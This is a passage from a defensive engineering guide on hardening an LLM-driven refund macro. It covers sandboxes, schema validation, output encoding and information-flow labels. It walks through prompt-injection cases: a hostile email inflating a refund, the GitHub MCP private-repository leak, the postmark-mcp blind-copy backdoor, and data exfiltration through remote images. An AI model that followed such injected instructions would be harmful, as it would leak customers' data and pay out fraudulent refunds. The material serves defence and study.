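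The same thing could happen to the shop. If the spreadsheet add-on is allowed to contact the spreadsheet company's domain, it may also be able to write customers' details into someone else's sheet.

Varda and colleagues prefer narrow functions to filtered web requests. To work correctly, a filter has to account for every header and parameter that could change a request's meaning. A function that takes an order number and an amount and requests a refund from the payment service can't change the shop's bank details, because it contains no code for doing so.

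The shop should also spend most of its review time on the components it builds itself. Across Anthropic's products, the hypervisors and gVisor were dependable, but the company's own proxy failed.

### Keeping credentials on the host

Code Mode's function calls already keep the access token on the host. For ordinary web requests, Cloudflare describes a gateway that also keeps the token on the host and adds it only to requests for one particular domain.

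Some software won't start without a key, so *Tracekit Box* puts a placeholder in the microVM. The host's proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only in one header and only for exact destinations. The proxy blocks the placeholder or the key if either appears anywhere else in traffic it can read. It also removes the key from responses, in case a service repeats it back.

Most web traffic is encrypted before it leaves the program, so the proxy has to decrypt it to add anything, and the software in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. A host function avoids both requirements because the host makes the encrypted request itself.

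Code in the sandbox can still use a credential that it can't read. If the proxy attaches the payment key to every request to the payment service, hostile code can request any payment that the key allows. The key's restrictions and the host's check on each amount are therefore still necessary.

### The refund macro's sandboxes

The main reason to isolate the fixed macro is the third-party software it loads, since no model-written code runs when the macro pays a refund. This software might include a library that opens email attachments, a package for sending mail and the spreadsheet add-on. If the developer installs them without a sandbox, they run with all of the host's permissions.

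The developer could divide up the work like this:

| Component | Files | Network | Credential | Caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email reader | The current email, read-only | None | None | 10 seconds, 256 MB |
| Refund policy and payment | The host's own | Payment service | Payment key, on the host | The policy's limits |
| Mail package | None | Mail service, through the proxy | Added by the proxy | 30 seconds, one message |
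| Spreadsheet add-on | None | Spreadsheet service, through the proxy | Added by the proxy | 30 seconds, one row |
| Bookkeeper's generated program | A read-only copy of the refunds sheet | None | None | 60 seconds, 512 MB, 500 order lookups |

The caps are starting points, and the developer should adjust them after timing some normal runs.

The email reader has the tightest limits because anyone can send it a file. If a hostile attachment took over the reader, it could return false text to the host. The attacker would gain little from that, since they could have written the same text in the email. If the reader crashes or runs out of time, the macro fails closed and passes the email to staff.

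The refund policy and the payment step stay on the host, because some code outside the sandbox has to hold the key and decide when to use it. This code should be short and load as little third-party software as possible.

The bookkeeper's program calls a lookup function on the host to get order details, and the function returns only the fields the report needs. The program outputs only the answer and perhaps a chart.

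Isolation also makes the macro harder to monitor. Companies that tried Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which ran inside a virtual machine, asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity there. The shop should therefore have the host log every request it receives from a sandbox, including those it refuses.

### Isolation between tools

A single sandbox around all this software would protect the host, but not the tools from each other. If the mail package and the spreadsheet add-on shared a container, either might be able to read or change the other's data.

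*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that keeps its tools isolated from one another. Each tool, called an app, includes plain-language instructions that tell a model how to use it. Every app runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. The operating system limits the system calls and resources a spoke can use, and a spoke can contact only its own app's web domain. A central program called the hub receives the user's request and chooses the app. If an email app then needs a file from a cloud drive, the exchange goes as follows.

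1. The email spoke asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file. It doesn't learn which app will provide it.
2. The hub replies with the format for the request and the response.
3. The email spoke sends its request. The hub compares it with its own plan for the task and asks the user to approve it, adding a warning if the plan didn't include it.
4. The cloud-drive spoke fetches the file, and the response returns through the hub, again with the user's approval.

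Ordinary code passes these messages along and drops any that have the wrong format. Since this step doesn't use a model, an injected instruction can't change how it handles messages.

The researchers compared this design with a similar assistant in which all the apps shared one model. In one test, a ride-hailing app contained an instruction to add 10 dollars to a rival's fares. The shared model read both apps' text and raised the rival's fare. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only the malicious app's own model, and a spoke with no app in it compared the two fares.

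In another test, with no attacker, a user told a medical app about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight. The shared model gave the travel app the medical history, whereas IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing it.

In the main test, 20.2 per cent of 1,598 attacks succeeded against the shared assistant. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6 per cent led to a request for the user's permission, always with a warning. Those attacks would fail only if the user refused. If users approved unsafe requests as often as they did with Hossain and colleagues' best screen (24.2 per cent), about 1.8 per cent of the attacks would succeed, although the two studies used different tasks and warnings.

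With isolation, the assistant answered as accurately on the tasks that used apps, but it took longer.

| Type of request | Shared assistant | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps that share data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

IsolateGPT took less than 30 per cent longer for about three-quarters of requests. It cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of the requests. The times don't include the wait for a person to answer, because the test approved every permission request automatically. Wu and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the absolute times and costs are out of date.

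A fixed macro should achieve the same separation with much less overhead. On requests that used several apps, planning and retrieving data from memory took up nearly 98 per cent of the extra time, mostly because each spoke's model had to make its own plan. The refund macro does neither, because the developer has already decided which tool runs next and which fields it receives. The host already does the hub's job, so the added overhead comes mainly from starting a few sandboxes. The macro can't rely on a user to approve each message, so the refund policy has to specify which messages are allowed.

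The shop should check whether a product's sandbox covers the tools before relying on it. Anthropic at first ran Claude Cowork's local MCP servers inside the virtual machine, but later moved them onto the user's computer, partly because some had to work with databases there. It now treats them like any other software a user installs.

Separate sandboxes also don't guarantee that the data passed between them is true. In Wang and Zheng's design, a developer can run a task as a series of stages, each with its own limits. For example, a stage that reads private data might have no network access. They point out that a compromised stage can still control what it passes to the next one. IsolateGPT has a similar limit. It is designed to stop an attack from spreading between apps, but it doesn't protect an app from a hostile email that the app itself reads.

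### When the permitted function is the attack

A malicious tool can do harm inside its sandbox, using only the access it needs for its job. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, was secretly copying every message to an outsider. The package used the name of Postmark, an email service that hadn't published it. The first fifteen versions worked normally, but the sixteenth added a line that put the outsider's address in the blind-copy field.

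None of the file or network limits described above would have stopped this. A mail tool needs the text of the message and a connection to the mail service, and this one used nothing else. Keeping the credential on the host would not have helped either, because the proxy would have attached it to a request that looked ordinary.

The refund policy might fail here too, because the host applies its rules on recipients before it calls the mail package, and the package could add the blind copy afterwards. Catching this requires a check on the final request. The proxy could decrypt the request and refuse any recipient except the customer. It would be simpler for the host to call the mail service directly, with a few lines of the developer's own code, instead of using the package.

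Pinning the package's version would also have helped a shop that had installed one of the first fifteen versions, because the shop would never have received the harmful line. Pinning works only for software that the shop runs itself, because the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time.

### Files that leave the sandbox

The bookkeeper's program has to return its answer from the sandbox, and deleting the sandbox afterwards doesn't make that answer safe. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that trusted programs on the host had acted on files that sandboxed coding agents had written, with effects outside the sandbox.

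The shop should therefore treat every exported file as untrusted. The host can create an empty output folder for each run and copy out only the files it expects, under names it chooses. No other program on the host should scan that folder or open its contents automatically.

The host should accept only inert formats, which hold data and nothing for another program to run. For the bookkeeper's report, plain text and PNG images are enough. Office documents, web pages and SVG images can carry scripts or macros, so the host should refuse them. It should check each file's contents as well as its extension, because a program can name a web page `chart.png`. A CSV file can carry formulas even though it is plain text, so the host should read its values and write them into a new sheet as text.

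Even an inert file can exploit a bug in the program that opens it. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same policy as the agent where possible. The shop can follow this advice by converting the chart in a second sandbox that has no network access or credentials, and showing the bookkeeper the converted copy.

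## Validating a model's response before the next tool receives it

A sandbox can't stop the refund macro from paying a wrong amount, so the host has to check the values themselves. It should run these checks in order and stop at the first failure:

1. **Size and encoding.** Confirm that the response is complete, no longer than a set limit and in valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text.
2. **Strict parsing.** Accept one JSON object and nothing else. JSON is a text format of named fields, which most tools use for messages.
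3. **Schema.** Check that every field is present, has the right type and is within its range.
4. **Allowed values.** Compare fields that have few legitimate values with an allowlist or a pattern.
5. **Trusted record.** Compare the values with facts that the sender couldn't have written, such as the order total.
6. **Rules relating several fields.** Check that the values make sense together.
7. **Preparation for the sink.** Put each value into a form that its destination can't mistake for a command.

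The host first runs the checks that take little compute, and most of the later checks depend on them. It can't look up an order until it has parsed the order number, and a huge response could exhaust the parser's memory unless the host has already checked its size.

### The two refund responses

The developer has already deleted `reply_cc`, so the model now returns four fields. Their schema might look like this:

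```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": ["string", "null"], "maxLength": 20 },
    "refund_amount": { "type": ["number", "null"], "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 5200 },
    "reason": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 },
    "reply_text": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 2000 }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "refund_amount", "reason", "reply_text"],
  "additionalProperties": false
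}
```

The maximum is 5,200 dollars because the shop's most expensive product, an espresso machine, costs that much. The last line disallows unlisted fields, so a response that still contained `reply_cc` would fail. The `null` option lets the model report that an email has no order number or amount, and the host passes such emails to staff.

| Check | Ordinary email | Hostile email |
|---|---|---|
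| Size and encoding | Passes | Passes |
| Strict parsing | Passes | Passes |
| Schema | Passes: 42.50 is a number between 0 and 5,200 | Passes: so is 4250.00 |
| Allowed values | Passes: A1043 has the form of an order number | Passes: same order number |
| Trusted record | Passes: the order total is 42.50 | **Fails: 4,250.00 is more than 42.50** |
| Rules relating several fields | Passes | Not reached |
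| Preparation for the sink | Done | Not reached |

The hostile response passes the first four checks because 4,250 dollars would be a reasonable refund on some orders. Only checking the amount against the record for A1043 shows that it's wrong for this order. The same check stops the refund to the customer in Lyon whose "42,50" lost its comma.

The host should check the status that comes with a response to confirm that it is complete before parsing the text. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a response can fail to match the schema because the model refuses to answer, a content filter interrupts the response, or the response reaches its output token limit. Setting that limit too low causes needless failures. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2 per cent of one model's answers to maths problems, while a limit of 1,024 cut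 off 0.2 per cent.

**Parsers** differ in how they treat odd input. If a response contains `refund_amount` twice, first as 42.50 and then as 4250.00, Python's standard parser keeps the second value, but another program might keep the first. A check could then approve one amount while the payment step sends the other. Python's parser also accepts `NaN`, the value that got past the prototype of ScopeGate. A few lines make it stricter:

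```python
def no_duplicates(pairs):
    if len(pairs) != len({name for name, _ in pairs}):
        raise ValueError("duplicate_field")
    return dict(pairs)

def refuse(constant):
    raise ValueError("bad_number")

data = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=no_duplicates,
                  parse_constant=refuse, parse_float=Decimal)
```

`Decimal` keeps amounts of money exact. From this point, the host should pass along only the parsed values, never the original text, because the next program might read it differently.

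The host should use the trusted record to confirm that the order exists, that it is recent enough for a refund, and that the email came from the address on the order. Anyone can type any address into an email's "From" line, so this last check works only for messages that the shop's mail server has authenticated. The host should also compare values only with fields that customers can't edit, such as the order total, and not with fields they can, such as the delivery notes.

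Comparing the refund with the order total doesn't catch every error. If a customer wants 10 dollars back for a missing lid and the model returns 42.50, the amount is still within the total. The host can catch this mistake by accepting only a figure that appears in the email or, if the customer has asked for a full refund in a form the host can recognise, the full order total. The host sends any other amount to staff.

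**Rules relating several fields** can sometimes go in the schema. Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* describes a bank-transfer tool whose schema requires an approval code for amounts above $10,000 and prevents a call from mixing the fields of an internal transfer with those of a wire transfer. A schema can require a code but can't establish that anyone approved the transfer. The demonstration publishes the correct code in the schema, and the article explains that a real bank would verify the approval on its server instead.

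JSON Schema has no standard way to compare one field's value with another's, or with a database, so the refund macro needs ordinary code for those checks. For example, the code can check that any amount in `reply_text` equals the amount refunded. Otherwise a customer could receive $42.50 and a message promising $4,250. It's safer still for the host, rather than the model, to write the sentence that states the amount.

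### How constrained decoding works

Many providers can make a response fit a schema while the model is writing it. The technique is called constrained decoding. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The software turns the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for valid text, and removes any token that would break those rules. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) expresses the step as a formula:

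q(v) = p(v) / Z if token v is valid, and q(v) = 0 if it isn't

Here p(v) is the model's original probability for the token, q(v) is the new one, and Z is the sum of the original probabilities of all the valid tokens.

Suppose the model has just written `"refund_amount":` and gives a probability of 0.5 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to the digit 4 and 0.2 to `null`. The schema allows a number or `null` but not text, so the software removes the quotation mark. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.5, which is Z, and dividing by Z raises the digit's probability to 0.6 and `null`'s to 0.4. If the schema had allowed only numbers, the model would have had to write a number even if the email contained no amount. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input doesn't fit the schema, and suggests telling it to return empty values in that case.

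The grammar used for constrained decoding accepts both 42.50 and 4250.00, so constrained decoding doesn't correct the amount when a hostile email changes which one the model is more likely to output.

### What valid form leaves unchecked

Constrained decoding fixes structural errors. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five small models 14 tasks each. Constrained decoding raised the share of responses that fitted the schema from between 78.6 and 100 per cent, depending on the model, to 100 per cent for all five. Two models that had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", returned correct numbers with constrained decoding. The faster of the two tools tested took a few milliseconds to prepare each schema.

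The schema did not make up for a model's failure to understand the task. One task needed two tool calls, a web search and an email, but the smallest model still made only the search, because the schema accepted a list with only one call. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models also return well-formed responses that contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from text. On Wikipedia passages, 99.97 per cent of GPT-5.4's responses fitted the schema, but only 48.6 per cent had every field right. The best model got 83.0 per cent of individual values right. In another test, a target age of "15 to 35 years" in a meeting transcript became "25 to 35" in the output, an error no schema could catch.

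These error rates probably overstate the errors to expect with a refund email. The benchmark counts "United States" as wrong if the expected answer is "American", many of its questions combine several passages, and the models' reasoning was turned off where possible. Newer models may also do better. Enforcing the schema barely affected accuracy, which is the more useful result. In a smaller test of three models on 115 meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

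A strict schema can make a small model less accurate. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that such a model may need space to work out its answer, which a rigid format can take away. The result can be what the paper calls "wrong answer, valid schema". A developer using a small model could let it work in plain text first, then convert the answer to JSON in a second call. Field names can also affect the output, because the model writes each name before its value. A field called `amount_requested` might produce a different number from one called `refund_due`, so a developer who renames a field should treat it as a change to the prompt.

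The host should run the full schema check itself even if the provider promises to enforce the schema. Providers support only part of JSON Schema, and software sometimes turns enforcement off silently. In tests for *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a script retried failed requests in a simpler mode that guarantees JSON but doesn't enforce the schema. In one run of 100 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55 used the simpler mode. The provider had rejected ten of those requests, and the other 45 had only exceeded its rate limit. A refund macro with the same fallback would lose schema enforcement whenever heavy traffic pushed it over the rate limit.

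### Output schemas in MCP

The host also has to check what tools return, because the payment step relies on the order lookup's result. The 28 July 2026 version of MCP is still current, since *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) schedules the next version for 30 March 2027.

Output schemas are still optional in that version of the Model Context Protocol. If a server declares one, it must return structured results that fit. The client, which is the host's side of the connection, "should" validate those results. A client that passes them on unchecked can still comply with the standard, so the shop should treat the check as compulsory.

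According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the July version also lets schemas use any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema and lets a result be any JSON value, such as a list or a single number. Model Context Protocol warns that older clients may reject results that aren't objects.

A validator often has no output schema to check against. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey from mid-2026, examined the code of 22 popular open-source MCP servers. Only three sent structured results. Eighteen sent text alone, including Stripe's toolkit for payment agents, and one declared output schemas that its own software then removed. The sample was chosen partly for variety, so these numbers aren't a reliable estimate for all servers. A post on Apple's developer forum, *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, describes a tool that declared a schema but returned no structured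 result.

The shop should write its own schema for each result it uses and parse text results as strictly as the model's response. It can also compare a result with the request that produced it. For example, the host should confirm that the payment service reports a successful refund of $42.50 on order A1043 before telling the customer anything.

A schema from someone else's server is untrusted. A malicious server can declare a schema that permits anything, or one that is very slow to check. A schema can also refer to another schema at a web address, and a client that fetches it automatically could contact a machine on the shop's private network. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids clients from fetching such references automatically. It recommends limits on a schema's depth and checking time, and says a client should reject a schema with a missing reference instead of treating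 it as permissive.

### Preparing values for each sink

A value that passes every check so far may still contain characters with a special meaning at its destination. An apostrophe in a customer's name is harmless in a plain-text email but can end a piece of text early in a database command. OWASP therefore recommends encoding output according to where it will be used. These Python examples show one safe pattern for each kind of sink:

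```python
# Database: send the value separately from the command
db.execute("SELECT total, email FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_id,))

# Program: pass a list of arguments, with no shell to interpret them
subprocess.run(["file", "--brief", "--", attachment_path], timeout=10, check=True)

# Web page or HTML email: turn special characters into plain text
body = "<p>" + html.escape(reply_text) + "</p>"

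# Link or remote image: allow one scheme and a few hosts
url = urlsplit(link)
if url.scheme != "https" or url.netloc not in {"shop.example", "images.shop.example"}:
    raise ValueError("link_refused")

# File: resolve the whole path, then check where it leads
folder = Path("/srv/refunds").resolve()
path = (folder / filename).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
    raise ValueError("path_refused")

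# Spreadsheet file: quote every cell and mark it as text
csv.writer(output, quoting=csv.QUOTE_ALL).writerow(["'" + reason])
```

**Databases.** The question mark in the query is a parameter, which prevents SQL injection. Parameters can't replace table or column names. If the model chooses one of those names, as it might for the bookkeeper's report, the host should check it against an allowlist.

**Programs.** The example starts the program without a shell because a shell gives special meaning to characters such as semicolons. The program could still treat a file name that begins with a hyphen as an option. The `--` marks the end of the options for many programs, but not all. Using a file name that the host generates avoids the problem altogether.

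Escaping HTML makes `<` and `>` display as ordinary characters. This works for text between tags, but it doesn't make a link safe, because a link that runs a script may contain no characters that need escaping. For refund replies, the simplest choice is to send plain text.

**Links and remote images.** An image can leak data without a click. If hidden instructions make a model add an image whose address contains a customer's order details, the reader's mail program may send those details to the attacker's server when it fetches the image. Plain-text email prevents this, but most mail programs still turn web addresses into clickable links, so the host should refuse any address in `reply_text` that isn't on the allowlist. If the host fetches a link itself, it should also refuse redirects to other hostnames. Model Context Protocol similarly lets clients load server-supplied icons only from HTTPS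 addresses or from data included in the message.

**Files.** A file name such as `../../keys.txt` leads out of the permitted folder, and a symbolic link inside the folder may do the same. Resolving the path before checking it reveals both. Another program could still swap the file for a link between the check and when the host opens it, so only the host should be able to write to that folder.

OWASP's *CSV Injection* lists six characters that can start a spreadsheet formula: the equals, plus, minus and at signs, the tab and the carriage return. Checking only the first character of the text isn't enough, because a comma or quotation mark further on could start a new cell. OWASP's method wraps each cell in quotation marks, doubles any quotation marks inside it and puts an apostrophe before the text, so `=1+2` becomes `"'=1+2"`.

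The developer should apply this to text columns only, since real negative numbers also begin with a minus sign. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, rates escaping as only moderately effective against formulas. Y-Security's *Testing for CSV Injection* (2026) recommends checking that the protection survives after the file is saved and reopened in Excel. If the shop writes to an online spreadsheet through the service's interface, it can usually avoid the problem by asking the service to store the value as text.

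### Why a command's name isn't enough

An allowlist of programs or tools leaves a large gap if it ignores their arguments. People mostly use the Unix program `find` to list files, but with the argument `-delete` it removes the files it finds, and with `-exec` it runs another program. Approving `find` by name alone permits all three uses.

The same is true of tool calls, since the refund tool is on the shop's list regardless of the amount a call requests. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* recommends putting a small gateway in front of each outside service to check whether the user may make the call with those parameters. The gateway should use fixed addresses and paths wherever possible and insert the remaining values into a reviewed template.

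For file searches, the shop could offer a function that takes one argument, the type of attachment, and accepts only "pdf" or "png". The function supplies the folder and every other option, so a model can't add `-delete`. This is safer than scanning commands for dangerous options, because a developer rarely knows every option of someone else's program.

The host also has to check the arguments that the tool will actually use. MCP now lets a server ask for some arguments in both the header and the body of a request, so that network equipment can route the request without reading the body. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports the security company Akamai's warning that a mismatch between the two could bypass security controls. For example, a gateway might approve a refund of $42.50 based on the header while the payment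 server reads $4,250 from the body. The gateway should read the body, or refuse any request in which the two differ.

Even a careful check of the arguments wouldn't stop the write-then-run chain described earlier, because the danger there was inside the script.

### When a check fails

The host can reject a response, ask the model to repair it or pass the case to staff. The choice should depend on which check failed.

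| Failure | What the host should do |
|---|---|
| Broken JSON or a missing field | Ask the model again, at most twice |
| A refusal, or no order number in the email | Pass the email to staff |
| Unknown order, wrong sender or an amount above the total | Stop and pass the email to staff, without asking the model again |
| The order system doesn't answer | Try the lookup again later, and pay nothing until it works |
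| The payment service doesn't confirm the refund | Find out whether it paid before doing anything else |

A model can repair broken JSON because it only has to write the same facts correctly, but an amount above the order total should go to staff. If the host told the model that the limit was 42.50 dollars, the model would probably return 42.50, and the macro would pay a refund in response to an email meant to steal 4,250. The honest customer in Lyon will also have to wait for staff, but someone can settle her case in a minute.

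Every retry is also another chance for a bad response to pass the checks. If a hostile email has a 5 per cent chance of producing a harmful response that passes, the chance of at least one passing rises to 14 per cent over three independent attempts and 40 per cent over ten. An attacker can also resend the email, so the host should count attempts per order as well as per message.

Advice differs on how much to tell the model about an error. Model Context Protocol recommends passing errors from tools to the model so it can correct itself. The Agentic AI Foundation's example depends on this, since the agent repairs its call after the bank's tool server returns an error that names the missing field. NVIDIA advises trapping outside error messages and replacing them with a vague message, so an attacker can't use them to learn about the system behind the model.

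A fixed list of error codes gives most of the benefit of both. The host translates each failure into one of its own codes, such as `missing_field` or `bad_number`, and sends the model only that code, which is enough for the model to repair a malformed response. This also blocks the hostile error message described earlier, because no text from a third-party tool reaches the model. The host should log the full message for staff to read.

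These checks depend on the macro failing closed, meaning that the payment runs only if every check has returned an explicit pass. Developers usually write the code for an amount that is too high but forget the case in which the order system times out and the host has no total to compare. In some programming languages, a missing total counts as zero, or the comparison raises an error that a general error handler then ignores.

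### Avoiding half-finished runs

A macro can also fail after some of its actions have taken effect. If the mail service is down, the customer may have a refund but no reply. If staff then rerun the whole macro, the customer may get two refunds.

The first defence is staging, which means preparing every action before carrying out any of them. The host should validate the amount, the finished reply and the spreadsheet row before it pays. If the reply contains a forbidden link, the host then stops the run without having to reverse a payment.

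The host should also record its progress in the shop's database:

1. Save the approved amount, reply and row under a single key, such as `refund-A1043`, with the status "ready".
2. Send the payment with that key, then change the status to "paid".
3. Send the reply, then change the status to "mailed".
4. Add the row, then change the status to "finished".

After a crash, the host reads the status and continues from the first unfinished step. It uses the saved values and doesn't call the model again, because a second response might contain a different amount.

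If the host crashes after an action but before changing its status, it cannot tell whether the action happened. For the payment, the idempotency key lets the host safely send the identical request again. Services may discard keys after a while, so the host should look up the refund before repeating a request from several days ago. The spreadsheet row can include the key so that the host can check whether the row is already there. Many mail services offer no equivalent, but a duplicate apology does little harm.

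Rollback undoes steps that have already run. It works well inside a database, where the host can unmark an order if the payment service definitely refused the refund. If the outcome is unknown, the order should stay marked, because unmarking it would allow a second payment. Nobody can unsend an email, and the shop can recover a mistaken payment only by asking the customer to return it. This is a reason to pay before sending the reply, since failing to tell a customer about a refund does less harm than announcing one that wasn't paid.

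Some jobs can stop at the staging step. NVIDIA advises against letting a model's request make lasting changes when the service can work without them. Its example is a service that offers the user a pre-filled appointment form instead of making the booking. The shop could similarly save unusual refunds as drafts for staff to send.

### A second model as judge

Fixed checks can find a web address or a wrong amount in `reply_text`, but they can't detect a reply that makes no sense. A second model can read the draft and decide whether to hold it. It would probably catch the email that read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which passed every structural test in Chavan's study. It might also catch an insult, a reply to the wrong complaint, or a promise of a free espresso machine.

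The available measurements of such judges come from other tasks. In the test Hyrax described, the automated classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Singh and colleagues had both people and a model check the reference answers to their benchmark's Wikipedia questions, but samples suggested that about 3 per cent were still wrong. NVIDIA says that its own safety filters also sometimes block safe requests, especially when several run together.

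Suppose that 6 of the shop's 300 weekly replies are bad, and that a judge catches 89 per cent of those and wrongly holds 5 per cent of the good ones. Staff would review about 20 replies a week, about five of them bad, and a bad reply would reach a customer roughly every week and a half. That may be worth the trouble for replies. For payments, an 11 per cent miss rate would be unacceptable, because comparing each amount with the order total catches every amount above it.

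A judge is vulnerable to the same attack as the first model. If it reads the hostile email, the false note from the accounts team may lead it to accept 4,250 dollars as correct. The host should therefore give the judge only the draft reply and the facts from the order record. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a hostile email can still influence the first model's draft.

The judge should return only "send" or "hold", and the host should treat any other output as "hold". A "send" must never override a failed check.

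The shop could also do without free text. Most refund replies fall into a few types, so staff could write five or six templates and have the model choose one by number. The host would fill in the customer's name, the product and the amount from the order record. The replies would sound less personal, but the most an attacker could do is make the shop send the wrong template.

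## Tracking untrusted data from one tool to the next

Suppose the shop starts accepting complaints from gift recipients. They write from their own email addresses and quote a gift code from the packing slip, and the host accepts the code in place of a matching email address. The developer also lets the model read the order's delivery note to make the replies friendlier.

Ben writes that the kettle Ana gave him arrived cracked. In her delivery note, Ana asks the courier to use the side gate because she will be in hospital until the 14th. The model drafts a reply with an apology for the kettle and a hope that Ana will be home from hospital by the 14th.

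The reply passes every check described so far. It is short, contains no links, states the right amount and goes to the person who wrote in. But the gift code shows only that Ben has seen the packing slip, which he could have taken from Ana's recycling bin, and the reply tells him that her house is empty. The host can't catch this by examining the text, because the same sentence would be fine in a message to Ana, so it has to track where the words came from.

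### The GitHub case

A demonstration in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) leaked private data in much the same way. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and its MCP server lets an agent read and change them. The data took this path:

1. A stranger posted an issue, which is a bug report or request, in a user's public repository.
2. The user asked an agent to look at the open issues, and the stranger's text entered the agent's context.
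3. The agent read the user's private repositories, as the text instructed.
4. The agent put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository that anyone could read.

The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. The server worked as designed, and the user's account had permission for each call. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the leak but would also block legitimate work that needs two repositories. A more precise rule must depend on what the agent has already read.

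### Labels and how they combine

A provenance label on a value records where the value came from and who may see it. Information-flow control attaches these labels to data, carries them along as programs and models use the data, and checks them before a tool call takes effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a label with two parts. One part marks the value as "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have influenced it, and the other lists the people who may read it.

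When a program or model makes a new value from several inputs, the result is as untrusted and as secret as its most restricted input. With two inputs, whose readers are R₁ and R₂:

- trust = untrusted if either input is untrusted, and trusted otherwise
- readers = R₁ ∩ R₂, meaning the people who appear in both sets

The rule is deliberately cautious. It assumes that every input could have affected every word of the model's output, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context the model used.

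Here are the labels in four steps of Ben's refund request:

| Step | Value | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The email arrives | Ben's message | Untrusted | Ben, staff |
| 2. The model extracts the request | Order number, gift code, reason | Untrusted | Ben, staff |
| 3. The host looks up the order | Order total | Trusted | Ana, staff |
| | Delivery note | Untrusted | Ana, staff |
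| 4. The model drafts a reply from the email and the note | `reply_text` | Untrusted | Staff |

At step 4, only staff may read both the email and the note ({Ben, staff} ∩ {Ana, staff} = {staff}), so the host refuses to send Ben the reply. If the developer stops showing the model the delivery note, the draft depends only on Ben's own email, and the host can send it.

The host makes an exception at step 3. Ben's order number determined which record the host fetched, so under the strict rule the whole record would also take on his restrictions. Once the gift code matches the order, the host uses the labels stored with the record instead. In security research, endorsement means treating an untrusted value as trusted, and declassification means letting more people read a secret one. The developer should write down each decision to do either, because a mistake undoes the protection.

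The trust label determines whether the host may pay an amount. The host may pay the order total because it is trusted, but it may pay the model's `refund_amount`, whether that is $42.50 or $4,250, only after the amount passes the checks against the order record, which act as an endorsement.

The host also has to keep each label with its value after the run. If it writes Ben's reason into the spreadsheet without the label, the bookkeeper's report will have no record that a stranger wrote the reason.

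Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies the same labels to the GitHub case, marking the issue as untrusted and the private repository's contents as private. A policy then prevents an agent with both in its context from posting anything publicly. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can continue uninterrupted. GitHub's MCP server can now return these labels with its results if the user turns the feature on.

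### One model plans and another reads

These rules soon cause problems for an agent that reads as it works. After it reads one untrusted email, its whole context is untrusted, and the host has to refuse any payment it requests.

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no untrusted text. That text goes to a reading model, which has no tools. In the stricter versions, the reading model returns only typed values, such as a number, a date or a choice from a list. Ordinary code stores each answer in a variable, and the planning model refers to the variable by name without receiving its contents.

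Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to email the quarterly refund total to the accountant, whose address is in the minutes of the last meeting. The planning model produces a plan to fetch the minutes, have the reading model find the address, calculate the total and send the message. Hidden text in the minutes can't add a payment, because the plan doesn't contain one and the reading model can't call a tool. But the hidden text can still make the reading model return an attacker's address. To avoid emailing the total to that address, the system must label the address as untrusted and run a check before sending the message.

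### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the two models with labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it runs:

1. The planning model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model and stores the structured answer.
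4. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and carries this information over to any value computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. Each policy is a short Python function.

For example, one policy allows a password change only if the new password came from the user. A similar policy for the bookkeeper's message would block an address that came from the minutes, even if it was the accountant's correct address.

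### What AgentDojo measures

Most of the figures for these systems come from AgentDojo, which contains 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals in its four simulated settings. A tester runs each ordinary task alone, then repeats it with each attacker's goal from the same setting planted in data that the agent will read. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the three usual measures:

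- Clean utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
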